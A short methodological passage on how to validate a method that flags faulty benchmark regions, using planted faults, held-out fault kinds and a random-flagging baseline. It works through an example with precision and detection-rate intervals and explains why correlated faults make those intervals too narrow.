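An evaluator can combine these designs as follows:

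1. Write down what counts as a fault, and fix the selection rule before running the method on any test data.
2. Plant several kinds of fault, each at several strengths, such as in 10%, 50% and 100% of a region's tasks. Check that each one changes what the scoring rule receives or returns.
3. Include plenty of sound regions, among them some where the candidate really is better. Give them harmless edits of the same length and style, so that the method can't recognise the editing.
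4. Hold out whole kinds of fault. Develop the method on some kinds and test it on others.
5. Compare the results with flagging the same number of regions at random.
6. Report precision and detection rate with intervals, both overall and for each kind of fault.
7. Run the method on a real benchmark, and have experts review the flagged regions and a random sample of the others without knowing which is which.

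Suppose the test set has 150 regions, and 30 of them contain planted faults. The faults are of three kinds that the method's developers never saw, with ten regions for each kind. The method flags 28 regions, and 21 of them are faulty.

| | Method | 28 regions at random |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty regions flagged | 21 | 5.6 on average |
| Precision (95% interval) | 75% (55% to 89%) | 20% |
| Detection rate (95% interval) | 70% (51% to 85%) | 19% |

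The method is clearly better than random flagging, but the interval of 51% to 85% treats the 30 faults as independent, which they are not. For example, the method might have found all ten faults of the first kind, all ten of the second and one of the third. In that case, the evidence about a fourth kind of fault would be closer to three observations than to 30, and the detection rate for that kind could be anywhere from near zero to near 100%. Adding more kinds of fault would therefore improve the test more than adding more examples of the same three.

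Precision would also be lower on a real benchmark with fewer faults. If 5% of regions were faulty instead of 20%, the same error rates would give a precision of 39%.
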